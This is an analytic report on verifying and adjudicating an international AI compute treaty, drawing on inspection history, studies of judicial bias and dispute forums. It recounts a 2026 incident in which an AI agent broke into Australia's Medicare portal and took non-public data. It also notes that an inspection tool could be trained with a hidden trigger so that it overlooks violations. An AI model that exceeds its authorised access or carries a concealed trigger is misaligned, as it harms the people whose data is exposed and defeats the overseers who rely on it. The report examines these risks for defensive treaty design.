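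Even yes-or-no answers can reveal roughly what the hall's total was if A can keep asking. Suppose A may ask whether the total was below any number it chooses. A can start with a range of zero to $2 \times 10^{26}$ and halve it with each answer, so after ten answers it knows the total to within about $2 \times 10^{23}$. The agreement should therefore fix both the question and how often A may ask it.

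### Does better analysis make the problem worse?

Daley argues that AI will improve both checking and spying during inspections. A series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. An inspecting state can also store the data and analyse them years later with better systems. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, because the inspected state would respond by releasing less, which would leave the inspecting state less certain and lead it to demand more.

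This is possible but not inevitable. Suppose A needs ten visits a year to reach the detection rate it wants, and better analysis cuts that to five. B loses as many secrets as before if each visit reveals twice as many, but a quarter fewer if each visit reveals only 50% more. The result depends on whether analysis improves faster at detecting violations or at extracting other secrets, and nobody has measured this for AI data centres.

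Some secrets would leak even without an agreement. A can already combine satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records, and B can't prevent this by refusing inspectors. Only the additional secrets that inspections expose should count against inspections. That additional loss could still be serious, since one inside reading of how B uses its chips may let A make sense of years of outside observations.

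Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The inspectorate would specify what each channel can reveal besides compliance, test whether repeated questions or combination with other data could reveal more, limit how long anyone keeps the results, and give B records it can audit. He cites research that reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but accepts that whether this would work against a determined state is still conjecture. Before signing, the parties could at least test the filtering by giving a team of analysts the filtered output from a mock data centre and seeing what they can infer.

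### How spying damaged the inspections in Iraq

A seemingly simpler solution is a neutral inspectorate that could see everything and tell A only whether B complied. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that developers confidentially file detailed hardware inventories with a central body, much as states file nuclear declarations with the IAEA. She rates this as hardly feasible for now because no body has the power to require it. Such a body would also have to protect the inventories from A's spies, and the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) did badly at a similar task in Iraq.

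The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to oversee the removal of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments. According to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on a study by Gregory Koblentz, the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup against Saddam Hussein. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had also, without UNSCOM's knowledge, hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras.

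Iraq's own arrangements made the conflict worse. The Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, who lived in palaces big enough to conceal weapons work. Inspectors could hardly check the office or the palaces without learning things that would help someone kill him. Saddam and his officials discuss this danger in captured recordings, and most of the obstruction happened at sites of this kind.

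Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. This was reasonable at first, since Iraq concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. A refusal is good evidence of guilt only if innocent states seldom refuse. If 90% of guilty states and 10% of innocent ones would turn inspectors away, a refusal raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 90%. If 80% of innocent states would also refuse because they have other secrets to protect, the probability rises only to 53%.

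Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is too confident, because the United States also wanted Saddam gone and might have found fault with any inspection. But they are right that Iraq had a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with hidden weapons, and that the spying strengthened it.

B would have similar reasons to keep inspectors out of a hall that its intelligence service uses. It could reduce the risk by examining every device before it enters the building and by allowing data out only through a channel that both sides can record. Neither precaution would stop an inspector from telling his government what he saw. In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body that employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Iraq didn't let the new inspectors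 in until November 2002, four months before the invasion.

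## Making the body impartial

Employing inspectors directly, as UNSCOM's successor did, makes it harder for governments to give them orders, but an inspector may still believe one government more readily than another. Kirchmair (2022), in *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism to Serving the Community*, draws the usual distinction between independence, which is freedom from outside influence such as pressure, threats or inducements, and impartiality, which is the absence of prejudice about the dispute or the parties.

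An inspector can be impartial without being independent, for example if she is on loan from A's intelligence service but reads B's logs fairly. She can also be independent, with a job for life, and still assume that B always cheats. B can't observe an inspector's biases, so it judges by facts it can check, such as who pays her and where she used to work. Kirchmair endorses a test under which such facts must not raise a reasonable concern that a judge is biased. A body that fails this test may still be fair, but B will have a plausible excuse for ignoring it.

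### How international judges vote

Courts are the best place to look for measurements of bias, because many publish how each judge voted. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has 15 permanent judges, each from a different state. A state that is party to a case and has no national on the bench may appoint an ad hoc judge for that case. Lord Phillimore, who helped design this system in 1920 for the court's predecessor, thought that national judges would protect the parties' interests and help the court understand specialised questions.

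*Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (Posner and de Figueiredo, 2005) studied the court's cases from 1946 to 2004. It coded each vote as for the applicant (the state that brought the case) or for the respondent, and tested whether ties between the judge's country and the parties helped predict the vote. Judges voted for their own state, or the state that had appointed them, about 90% of the time. When their own state wasn't involved, they tended to favour states about as rich as their own and, less clearly, states with a similar political system or culture.

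To measure similarity, let $j$, $a$ and $r$ be the democracy scores of the judge's country, the applicant and the respondent. The measure is

$$|j-r|-|j-a|,$$

which is positive when the judge's country is closer to the applicant. On a scale from −10 to 10, a judge from a country that scores 5, hearing a case that a state scoring 8 brings against one scoring −7, gets $12-3=9$. If judges ignored such things, this number would not help to predict their votes.

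The 90% also needs a baseline. If the other judges had backed the same states 85% of the time, it would be little evidence of bias. Ma and Guo's *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* compared judges who had a tie to one of the parties with judges who had none, using cases from 2005 to 2016. It again found strong evidence that judges favour their own or appointing states. It also found strong evidence that judges favour states that share their language, whereas the earlier study had found a preference for states of similar wealth. The home-state effect looks solid, but it is much less certain which kind of similarity sways the other judges.

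Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, used non-unanimous votes up to January 2023 to place judges on a scale, with those who often voted together close to each other. He then compared their positions with those of their countries, estimated from votes in the UN General Assembly. The main division in both the court and the Assembly was between pro-Western and anti-Western positions, and judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to favour anti-Western litigants. Posner and de Figueiredo had found no significant effect of NATO membership or the Cold War. The difference may be due to Dyevre's finer measure or to the 18 additional years of cases.

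These studies can't fully separate bias from honest disagreement about law. Two judges who trained in the same legal tradition may vote alike without caring who wins. The coding is also crude, since it reduces a judge's vote on a case with several claims to one number. And states choose which disputes to bring to the court, so its record may be a poor guide to how judges would handle disputes that great powers keep away from it.

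Governments also choose ad hoc judges who are likely to agree with them. Ma and Guo cite an older count by Il Ro Suh, covering 1922 to 1967, in which ad hoc judges supported the government that appointed them in 108 of 119 instances, or 91%. Permanent judges supported their home state about 70% of the time. The gap suggests that governments' choice of sympathetic judges accounts for part of the 90%.

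Openly partisan judges do less damage than one might expect from the 90% figure. If each party has one, they cancel out, and even one alone has a limited effect. Suppose the other 14 judges on a bench of 15 vote independently and are equally likely to vote either way. Adding a judge who always supports A raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If instead all 15 lean slightly towards A, each voting for it 55% of the time, A wins 65% of its cases. Dyevre's result is therefore more worrying for an AI tribunal, because A and B would probably stand at opposite ends of the division he describes, and most of the judges would lean one way or the other.

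The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights is more encouraging. Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) analysed dissents by the court's judges and found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias in which governments they supported. It did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government. The judges differed mainly in how readily they would overrule governments in general.

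Dissents can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. The European court also mostly hears complaints by individuals against states that belong to the same regional organisation and accept much the same law. A dispute between A and B would be more like an ICJ case, so a designer should give the ICJ studies more weight.

The European court's main panels have seven judges, or 17 for the most important cases, and always include the judge from the accused state. If each of the other judges independently has an 80% chance of finding a violation, the national judge's vote decides about 8% of seven-judge cases and about 0.6% of 17-judge ones. But *Motivations of individual judges and how they act as a group* points out that judges don't vote independently. A committed national judge may win over colleagues during deliberations, and professional staff can also affect the decision. An inspectorate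 would be especially exposed to this kind of influence because its staff would write the reports that everyone else votes on.

### Appointment and reappointment

A 2010 reform of the European Court of Human Rights provides unusually good evidence on how job security affects impartiality. Judges had served renewable six-year terms, so a judge who wanted to stay needed the support of the government whose cases she was hearing. The reform introduced single nine-year terms, which also applied to judges already on the bench. Because the incentive changed suddenly while many of the judges stayed, researchers could separate its effect from the effect of appointing different judges. The judges' tendency to favour their nominating states fell significantly. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, likewise finds that judges wrote more opinions criticising those states and fewer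 defending them after the reform.

*Shaping the Bench* disputes the common belief that renewable terms weaken judges' independence. It examined every possible reappointment to the Court of Justice of the European Union, where judges vote in secret. Governments considered judges' ideology despite the secrecy, but they also wanted influential judges, and they reappointed most incumbents. This is a useful warning against relying on secret votes. The high reappointment rate is weaker as a defence of renewable terms, because judges who feared losing their jobs may have kept them by being careful.

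However, a long single term does not change how governments choose judges in the first place. Voeten's *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments* found that governments select judges partly by how active they want the court to be. A tribunal for A and B could reduce this influence by having each government propose several candidates and letting a panel of judges from other courts choose among them.

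The head of an inspectorate needs the same protection. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would give the Director-General a four-year term, renewable once, and let the Executive Council remove him at any time by a two-thirds vote without giving a reason. In his fourth year he might have to accuse a Council member whose vote he would need a few weeks later to be reappointed. A single seven-year term would be better, with removal only for serious misconduct confirmed by an independent tribunal. The parties could then be stuck with a mediocre Director-General for seven years, but that is a smaller drawback than having one who depends on the Council's votes.

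The draft lets both the accuser and the inspected state reject inspectors, which creates a similar problem. This keeps obvious partisans out, but it also lets states exclude people who are good at finding violations. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, as its agreement with the agency allowed. If inspectors learn that they may lose future work over a tough report, even an honest one may soften her language. The AI agreement could give each state a small, fixed number of rejections, to use when its agency draws up the list of inspectors and never during a case.

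### Voting in one's own case

The articles of the MIRI draft don't bar an accused state from voting on its own conduct. Negotiators would have to add a rule against this, perhaps in the still unwritten annex on the Council.

They would need to word the rule carefully. If A and B both stand aside, 13 of the Council's 15 members remain. A finding would take seven votes if the rule requires a majority of those entitled to vote, but eight if it requires a majority of the whole Council. If eight votes are needed, B loses nothing by standing aside, because its absence has the same effect as a vote against, while the accusation loses A's vote.

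Recusal (standing aside because of a personal interest) also leaves the parties' allies free to vote. If A and B each have three close allies on the Council, recusal removes only two of eight partisan votes, so it mostly improves the appearance of impartiality. In a council made up only of the United States and China, recusal would remove both members, so such a body needs an outsider to decide on violations.

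Article 27 of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but permanent members have seldom done so in recent decades. Courts provide better precedents for recusal. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in 2009 that judges must not sit in individual cases against their own state. Kirchmair proposes that judges at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) should voluntarily do the same, and argues that the other party would then have no ground for appointing an ad hoc judge. But the ICJ's statute also lets each party appoint one when neither has a national on the bench, so an AI tribunal's rules would also have to prohibit those appointments.

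Excluding both kinds of judge removes what Phillimore valued, a person on the bench who understands how the accused state works. That loss could matter a great deal in an AI dispute, since B may organise its laboratories, chips and records quite differently from A. A better compromise is to let each side appoint an expert who attends the deliberations and answers questions but doesn't vote.

### Money, place and tips

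Under the MIRI draft, members fund the agency through assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of the budget based on the UN's scale. The United States pays 22% and China about 20% under that scale. Members may also give money voluntarily, but only for purposes such as safety research and helping other members build capacity. This restriction is sensible because a state that could pay for particular inspections could also choose whom to inspect.

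Compulsory shares don't stop a state from withholding its money. If either of the two largest payers stopped, the agency would lose at least a fifth of its income, so it might hesitate to accuse either of them. Researchers have measured this effect much less than they have measured judges' votes, so its size is hard to judge. A reserve equal to a year's budget would at least give the inspectors time to finish an unpopular investigation. The agreement could also suspend the votes of members in arrears, as the UN does in the General Assembly once a state owes two years' contributions.

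The host country can influence the body because it issues visas, controls the local telephone networks and can watch who visits. In 1988 the UN General Assembly moved a debate to Geneva after the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa for New York. Choosing a neutral host country doesn't keep other countries' spies away. In April 2018 the Dutch government expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment near the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague. A small neutral country is still the best choice for an AI agency, but it will need help to protect the building from much larger intelligence services.

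The tips an agency receives can also bias its findings. The MIRI draft calls members' own information gathering "a key source of information" for the agency. Suppose members A and B each commit ten violations. A has excellent satellites and spies, so it finds and reports six of B's violations, while B finds and reports only one of A's. If the inspectors treat every tip the same way and confirm all seven, the published record will show six violations by B and one by A, even though both committed ten and nobody at the agency was unfair.

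The agency should therefore choose a substantial share of its inspections itself, partly at random, and report those results separately. It should also check the evidence members give it, so that it doesn't lend its credibility to forgeries. The United States gave the IAEA documents that supposedly showed an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

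### Three disputes at the OPCW

The OPCW has faced most of these pressures. In 2000 its members unanimously re-elected its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. Two years later the United States led a campaign to remove him, accusing him of financial mismanagement, a confrontational style and taking initiatives without consulting the members. Bustani replied that he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that inspections there would have interfered with American plans for war.

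The OPCW did have serious budget problems, partly because its members paid late. A no-confidence motion against the director-general failed in the Executive Council in March 2002. In April a special conference of all members dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, so the votes of about a third of the 145 members were enough to remove him. A tribunal that hears complaints from the staff of international organisations ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he didn't return to his post.

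Whatever Washington's main motive was, later directors-general could see that they might lose their jobs if they offended a great power. The convention had no clause that allowed members to dismiss its director-general at will, but 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani anyway. The MIRI draft has such a clause, so ten Council members could lawfully dismiss its Director-General.

A dispute over the OPCW's powers followed in 2018. Until late 2017, a joint team of the UN and the OPCW identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for some attacks and Islamic State for others. Russia then vetoed the team's renewal. The OPCW's own fact-finding mission could report that an attack had happened but not who carried it out. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 for a British proposal to let the organisation identify the attackers.

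Supporters of the change argued that a ban means little if nobody may name those who break it, and that one state's veto shouldn't protect its ally. Russia and Syria argued that the convention gave the OPCW no such power and that the members were usurping the role of the Security Council. The supporters had the better argument about what an effective ban needs. But members created the power during a war, when everyone knew which government it was most likely to embarrass, so it was easy to portray as a weapon against that government. A and B should decide whether their inspectors may name a culprit before any violation occurs.

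The most bitter dispute was over an attack on Douma, a town near Damascus, on 7 April 2018. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Three influential members had therefore taken a public position on what had happened before the inspectors got there. In March 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon.

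Leaked documents then showed that some of its staff disagreed. Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, had concluded that two gas cylinders at the scene were more likely to have been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. That would have pointed away from the government, since the rebels had no aircraft. Another inspector complained that managers had altered a draft report and left out toxicologists' doubts that chlorine explained the victims' symptoms.

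The OPCW answered that Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and hadn't seen all the evidence, and that his colleague had left before the mission did most of its analysis. It added that outside engineers had reached the same conclusion as the mission. In January 2023 its new attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders, killing 43 people. Russia and Syria rejected the report. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, medical staff from Douma told reporters that officials had pressed them to deny the attack.

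The OPCW's conclusion is probably right, since the later investigation was broader and considered whether someone had staged the scene. The critics have a better case about procedure. The official inquiry into the leaks dealt with breaches of confidentiality and did not try to settle the scientific disagreement. The OPCW had no accepted way to publish a dissent alongside a reply, so the dissent came out in pieces, and governments quoted whichever pieces suited them.

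An AI inspectorate could attach signed minority opinions to its reports, as many courts do, and answer each technical point they raise. Dissenters would need secure jobs, and even then their governments would learn who had disagreed. But keeping dissent secret protected European judges less than hoped, and in the Douma case the secrecy didn't last.

The agency should publish its reasons when it clears a state as well as when it finds a violation. The MIRI draft forbids it to share information about a declared training run unless it finds a violation, so outsiders would learn if it treated one state harshly but not if it was lenient with another. The agency could let an outside panel read a random sample of these files without making the secrets in them public.

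### What is harder about AI

The OPCW guards against a biased laboratory by dividing samples from an inspection and sending them to at least two approved laboratories. These laboratories must regularly pass tests on samples whose contents the organisers know. Inspectors could do the same with training records by having a laboratory in A, one in B and one in a neutral state each repeat the same stretch of a declared run. To test the laboratories, they would also mix in records they know to be genuine or false.

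The agreement must also include a rule for when the laboratories disagree. If a finding requires all three to agree, B's laboratory has a veto. If two are enough, and the laboratories in A and B each support their own government, the neutral one decides every case. Most of the effort should therefore go into the neutral laboratory. It will need many AI chips, which American companies design and the United States can refuse to export, so the agreement should guarantee its supply. Split samples can't correct a biased choice of what to sample, so the inspectors should pick the records by a random method that both sides can check.

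Most people who can follow the records of a frontier training run learned to do so at a few companies in the United States and China, and many own shares in them. An inspector with shares in one country's leading company would gain if a rival country had to shut down a data centre. Inspectors should therefore sell such shares before they join, stay away from cases involving their former employer or its direct competitors, and wait perhaps two years before returning to the industry.

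Strict conflict-of-interest rules may leave too few inspectors in a field this small. Suppose an agency has 100 qualified applicants, of whom 80 have worked for frontier companies in the last five years. Excluding all 80 would leave 20 people, probably those with the least recent experience. The agency would do better to hire many of the 80, put people from both countries on each team and train its own recruits as fast as it can.

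The inspectors may also depend on AI tools to search millions of log entries, and a party or one of its companies may have made the best tool. Its maker could deliberately train it to overlook certain patterns. The tool could also be unfair unintentionally. If it was trained mostly on A's code, it may wrongly flag B's methods because they are unfamiliar. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of honest logs from A and 4% from B. If inspectors check 1,000 honest logs from each, A has to explain 10 false alarms and B has to explain 40, even though the inspectors used the same tool and threshold for both.

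To correct this, the agency could run one tool from each side and send every disagreement to human inspectors. It shouldn't clear a log just because one tool did, since that would give B another veto through its tool. It should also measure each tool's errors separately on A's records and on B's, and again after every update. These checks would catch accidental bias fairly well, but they are much less likely to catch a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a rare pattern appears in the logs. The agency therefore has good reason to repeat a random sample of the work by simpler methods.

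### Testing for bias

The most direct test of impartiality is to give panels the same case file with the states swapped. An evaluator would write, say, 40 realistic files and make two versions of each, one in which state A accuses state B and one in which B accuses A. The facts, evidence and quality of the arguments would be identical. Each inspector would see only one version of a file, chosen at random, and decide whether there had been a violation.

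If 20 inspectors each judge all 40 files, the evaluator gets 800 verdicts, about 400 for each accused state. Assuming the verdicts are independent, a test of this size would detect a difference about 80% of the time if the inspectors' true rate of finding a violation is 50% for state A and 60% for state B. Three panels judging one file each would show almost nothing. Participants may guess what the test is for, so the evaluator should mix the files with routine work and change details that would identify a country, such as the make of its chips.

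The countries in a real case can't be swapped, but the results of real cases can still show some signs of bias. Economists who study police searches compare how often searches of different groups find something illegal. Suppose 100 challenge inspections in country A find 30 violations, while 200 in country B also find 30. The success rates are 30% and 15%, which suggests that the agency sends inspectors into B on weaker evidence. A difference in the number of inspections alone would not suggest this, because B may cheat more often.

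The comparison can mislead if suspicions in A tend to be either very strong or very weak. The strong ones would raise A's average success rate even if the agency required the same minimum evidence in both states. An evaluator should therefore also read the borderline files, and count how many days the agency took to act on similar tips and how many follow-up checks it made before reporting.

For a council, the evaluator can use Dyevre's method to check how well members' votes in the General Assembly predict their votes on violations. Allies may agree for good reasons, so the evaluator also needs a benchmark for the council's votes. Before each vote, a few outside experts could assess the evidence from a version of the file that doesn't name the states. If the council departs from their assessment mainly when the accused is an ally or enemy of the majority, the council is not voting on the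 evidence.

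## Choosing who decides disputes, and by what procedure

A council of diplomats is badly placed to judge some disputes, however fairly it votes. A and B already disagree about a fact (whether the second run in B's hall continued the first) and about the meaning of the agreement (whether a continuation counts as part of the same run). If B turned inspectors away, A could also claim that B had no right to. If a model from the hall broke into A's hospital computers, A and B would have to settle whether B must pay for the damage.

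These disputes call for different people. An engineer can compare two saved copies of a model, but a judge is better qualified to decide what negotiators meant by a word. The disputes also differ in urgency. A refusal of access needs an answer within hours, because the party refusing can erase records while it argues, but a claim for damages can wait a year or two.

The Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, sorts disputes by type. Each country has a river commissioner, and the two try to settle ordinary questions together. If they fail to agree on a technical matter from a fixed list, such as the design of a dam, either side can take it to a neutral expert. Other disputes go to a court of arbitration. The system worked for the Baglihar dam, on which the expert ruled in 2007 after 21 months. But the two governments later disagreed about which procedure applied to two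 other projects. Pakistan asked for arbitrators and India for an expert, and in 2022 the World Bank appointed both. India then refused to take part in the arbitration. An AI agreement should therefore name one official who assigns each case to a procedure within a day, and neither side should be able to contest the assignment.

### What Australia could do about an American AI agent

In 2026, Australia faced a dispute over cross-border harm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, the company told the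 agency that runs the portal by emailing a public inbox for security tips. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct consequences minor.

Prosecution was possible in principle. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie named unauthorised access to restricted data as a relevant offence, though he couldn't tell whether anyone had committed it. An AI agent has no legal personality, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company or someone in it acted with intention or knowledge. Hattie thought this would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The federal police had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported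 a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. Whether OpenAI broke Australian law is therefore unresolved.

A regulator could not punish the delay either. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies acknowledged at a parliamentary hearing in October that they could choose whether to notify the authorities. The government now plans to make notification mandatory. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This would largely avoid the problem of proving intent, but the government doesn't expect to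 introduce its bill until 2027.

The political route worked best, without a ruling on who was responsible. Albanese complained directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman declined to appear before the parliamentary inquiry, but the company's chief strategy officer flew to Sydney, apologised and promised to notify victims immediately in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

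To bring a case against the United States, Australia would first have had to show that the United States had broken an international rule. DFAT's *Case studies on the application of international law in cyberspace*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry, explains that a government department's acts count as acts of its state. But OpenAI is a private company, and there is no sign that the US government directed the agent. Australia could instead have relied on due diligence, which CCDCOE's *Scenario 07*, a case study from a NATO-accredited research centre, describes as a duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used for wrongful cyber acts. *Scenario 07* lists Australia among 12 states that endorse this duty, but lawyers dispute whether it is binding. Australia's own version, reproduced on the Cyber Policy Portal, applies only to a state that knows of a wrongful act and is able to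 end it. OpenAI says it didn't learn of the intrusion until August, so the US government could hardly have known about it in June.

The other obstacle was the lack of a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. Australia has accepted its jurisdiction in advance, with exceptions, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which helps police gather evidence abroad, but the convention sends a dispute to a court or arbitrators only if both sides agree to that when the dispute arises.

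An AI treaty could remove both obstacles. Under *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, each state promises not to permit prohibited training by anyone in its jurisdiction, so a state bringing a complaint wouldn't have to prove that the other government ordered a company to do it. But the draft doesn't provide for compensation if a permitted model harms another country. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 would be a good template for such a provision. It makes the state that launches a satellite liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, whoever owns it and whether or not anyone was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor fell on northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

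Australia was also dealing with a friendly government in Washington and a company that volunteered the facts. B might be neither friendly nor forthcoming, so A would need a forum that B had accepted before anything went wrong.

### Five forums

**A political council** can meet within hours and consider intelligence in private, and states accept its authority when they join. Its drawbacks are that it is partial and that every government on it learns whatever the accuser reveals.

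The nuclear and chemical agreements both leave the central accusation to such a council. Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, most disputes about interpretation can go to three arbitrators, whose ruling binds both the state and the agency. But the state can't ask them to review the Board of Governors' most important finding, that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board can also demand urgent action during arbitration, so a state may have to comply before the arbitrators rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a suspected state ten days to answer another's questions. Two members can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree, although the organisation's political organs may ask the court for a non-binding opinion if the UN General Assembly authorises them to. The great powers have thus accepted inspectors in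 both fields without letting judges decide whether a state cheated, and they would probably want the same arrangement for AI.

The International Court of Justice could hear an AI dispute only if a compromissory clause, a treaty provision that lets parties take disputes to the court, gave it jurisdiction. The United States has grown wary of these clauses, and China commonly opts out of them when it joins a treaty. A judgment binds the two parties and can't be appealed, although either party can ask the court within ten years to reopen the case if a decisive new fact emerges.

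The court has become better at handling technical evidence. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina complained that a Uruguayan mill was polluting a shared river. Both governments had their scientists speak as advocates, so the other side couldn't cross-examine them as witnesses. The judges objected to this but assessed the data themselves, and two dissenting judges criticised them for not appointing independent experts. The court found that Uruguay had failed in its duties to inform and negotiate before it authorised the mill, but that Argentina hadn't proved the pollution.

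In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), Japan said it was killing whales for research, which the whaling treaty allows. Scientists from both sides gave evidence and faced cross-examination. The court asked whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims, and did not try to decide whether the research was good science. It found the design unreasonable, partly because Japan had barely considered methods that kill fewer whales and the programme had produced few scientific results.

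An AI tribunal could use the same test if B claimed that a run of $10^{25}$ operations fell under a medical exemption. The judges could ask whether B had considered a smaller model, why it chose that amount of compute, and whether any doctors had received the result. They wouldn't need to know whether the model was good at medicine to ask these questions.

Secret evidence is harder to handle, because the court can close a hearing to the public but each party normally sees everything the other gives the judges. In the *Corfu Channel* case of the 1940s, Britain refused to hand over naval orders on security grounds, and the judges drew no conclusion from the refusal. That would be a poor rule for B, which could then withhold its logs without hurting its case.

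**Arbitration.** Two states can agree to send a single dispute to arbitrators, or a treaty can let either side start a case. The parties can choose engineers as well as lawyers as arbitrators, and set their own timetable. The arbitrators' decision, called an award, is binding and usually final. In 2008, Sudan's government and the former southern rebels took their dispute over the boundaries of Abyei, an oil-producing region, to arbitration and received an award in about a year.

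Arbitrators also have a useful way to handle secrets. The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague that administers such cases, lets tribunals in disputes about outer space appoint a confidentiality adviser. The adviser reads the secret material and answers the tribunal's questions about it without showing it to the other side or the arbitrators. For B's hall, an adviser could read all the logs and report only whether any run had started from another run's parameters. A would still have to trust the adviser, so the two states should choose several in advance. They should also choose the arbitrators in advance, because a state could otherwise delay the case by not appointing its own.

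**A trade-style panel.** Until 1995, a ruling under the world's main trade agreement took effect only if every member accepted it, including the loser. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed the rule. Its members now have to adopt a panel's report unless they all agree to reject it, and the winner is unlikely to agree. This rule, called reverse consensus, also applies to requests for a panel, so the accused can delay a case only briefly.

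Reverse consensus would transform the US-China council that MIRI proposed in November 2025, because a panel's finding would stand unless both governments rejected it. Both accepted this rule for trade disputes when they joined the WTO, so they don't object to compulsory rulings on principle. But a state that loses a trade case might have to change a tariff, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up an advanced AI project.

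The weakness of the WTO's dispute system was how it appointed appeal judges. A losing state could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members and needed three to hear a case. Appointments required ordinary consensus, so any WTO member could block them. The United States, which accused the body of exceeding its powers and missing deadlines, began blocking all new appointments in 2017, and by 11 December 2019 only one member was left. A losing state can still appeal, and although the body can't hear the case, the appeal stops the panel's report from taking effect. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

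To avoid this, an AI agreement could keep each judge in office until a successor arrives and let an outside official fill any seat that stays empty for 60 days. The first ruling should also remain in force during an appeal, because otherwise B could keep training by filing one.

B is also likely to claim that national security excuses it. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on such a claim for the first time, after Russia restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The trade rules allow a state to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, including in an international emergency. Russia, with American support, argued that only the state could judge whether the exception applied. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency. It then asked only whether Russia was acting in good faith and whether the restrictions could plausibly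 be related to protecting its security. Russia passed this lenient test and won.

The panel's approach sensibly prevents a state from inventing an emergency, but it would do little to stop B. Two rivals in an AI race can nearly always point to real tension between them, and a secret training run plausibly relates to security. The United States also hasn't accepted the approach. When other panels rejected its security defence of steel tariffs in 2022, it appealed to the Appellate Body, which it had disabled. An AI agreement would therefore be better without a general security exception. It could protect military secrets through its rules on access, and let a state that can no longer accept the limits withdraw openly, as the MIRI draft allows with twelve months' notice.

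**An expert commission limited to facts.** In October 1904, Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia avoided war by sending the matter to a commission of five admirals, who reported in February 1905 that there had been no torpedo boats. Russia paid compensation. The admirals also assigned responsibility. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has a narrower procedure for disputes on subjects such as fishing and pollution, in which specialists only establish the facts. The two states must treat the specialists' findings as conclusive unless they agree otherwise.

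A fact-finding commission is the most promising forum for the dispute over B's hall. Its experts could work inside the building without removing the logs. A government also risks less by accepting a ruling on facts, since the experts can't use it to reinterpret the treaty. But a question that looks factual can easily contain a legal one. If A asks, "Did B conduct a run above the limit?", the experts have to decide what counts as one run. If A instead asks, "Did the second run start from parameters that the first produced?", they can leave that decision to someone else. The commission should also be free to answer that it can't tell.

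| Forum | Source of jurisdiction | Usual speed | Secret and technical evidence | Appeal | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political council | Membership | Days or weeks | Private sessions; relies on staff for analysis | Usually none | Whatever the agreement provides |
| International Court of Justice | Consent, in advance or for one case | About four years | Both parties see the evidence; can hear or appoint experts | None; can reopen for new facts | Binding on the parties |
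| Arbitration | A treaty clause or special agreement | One to four years | Specialist arbitrators; confidentiality adviser | Usually none | Binding on the parties |
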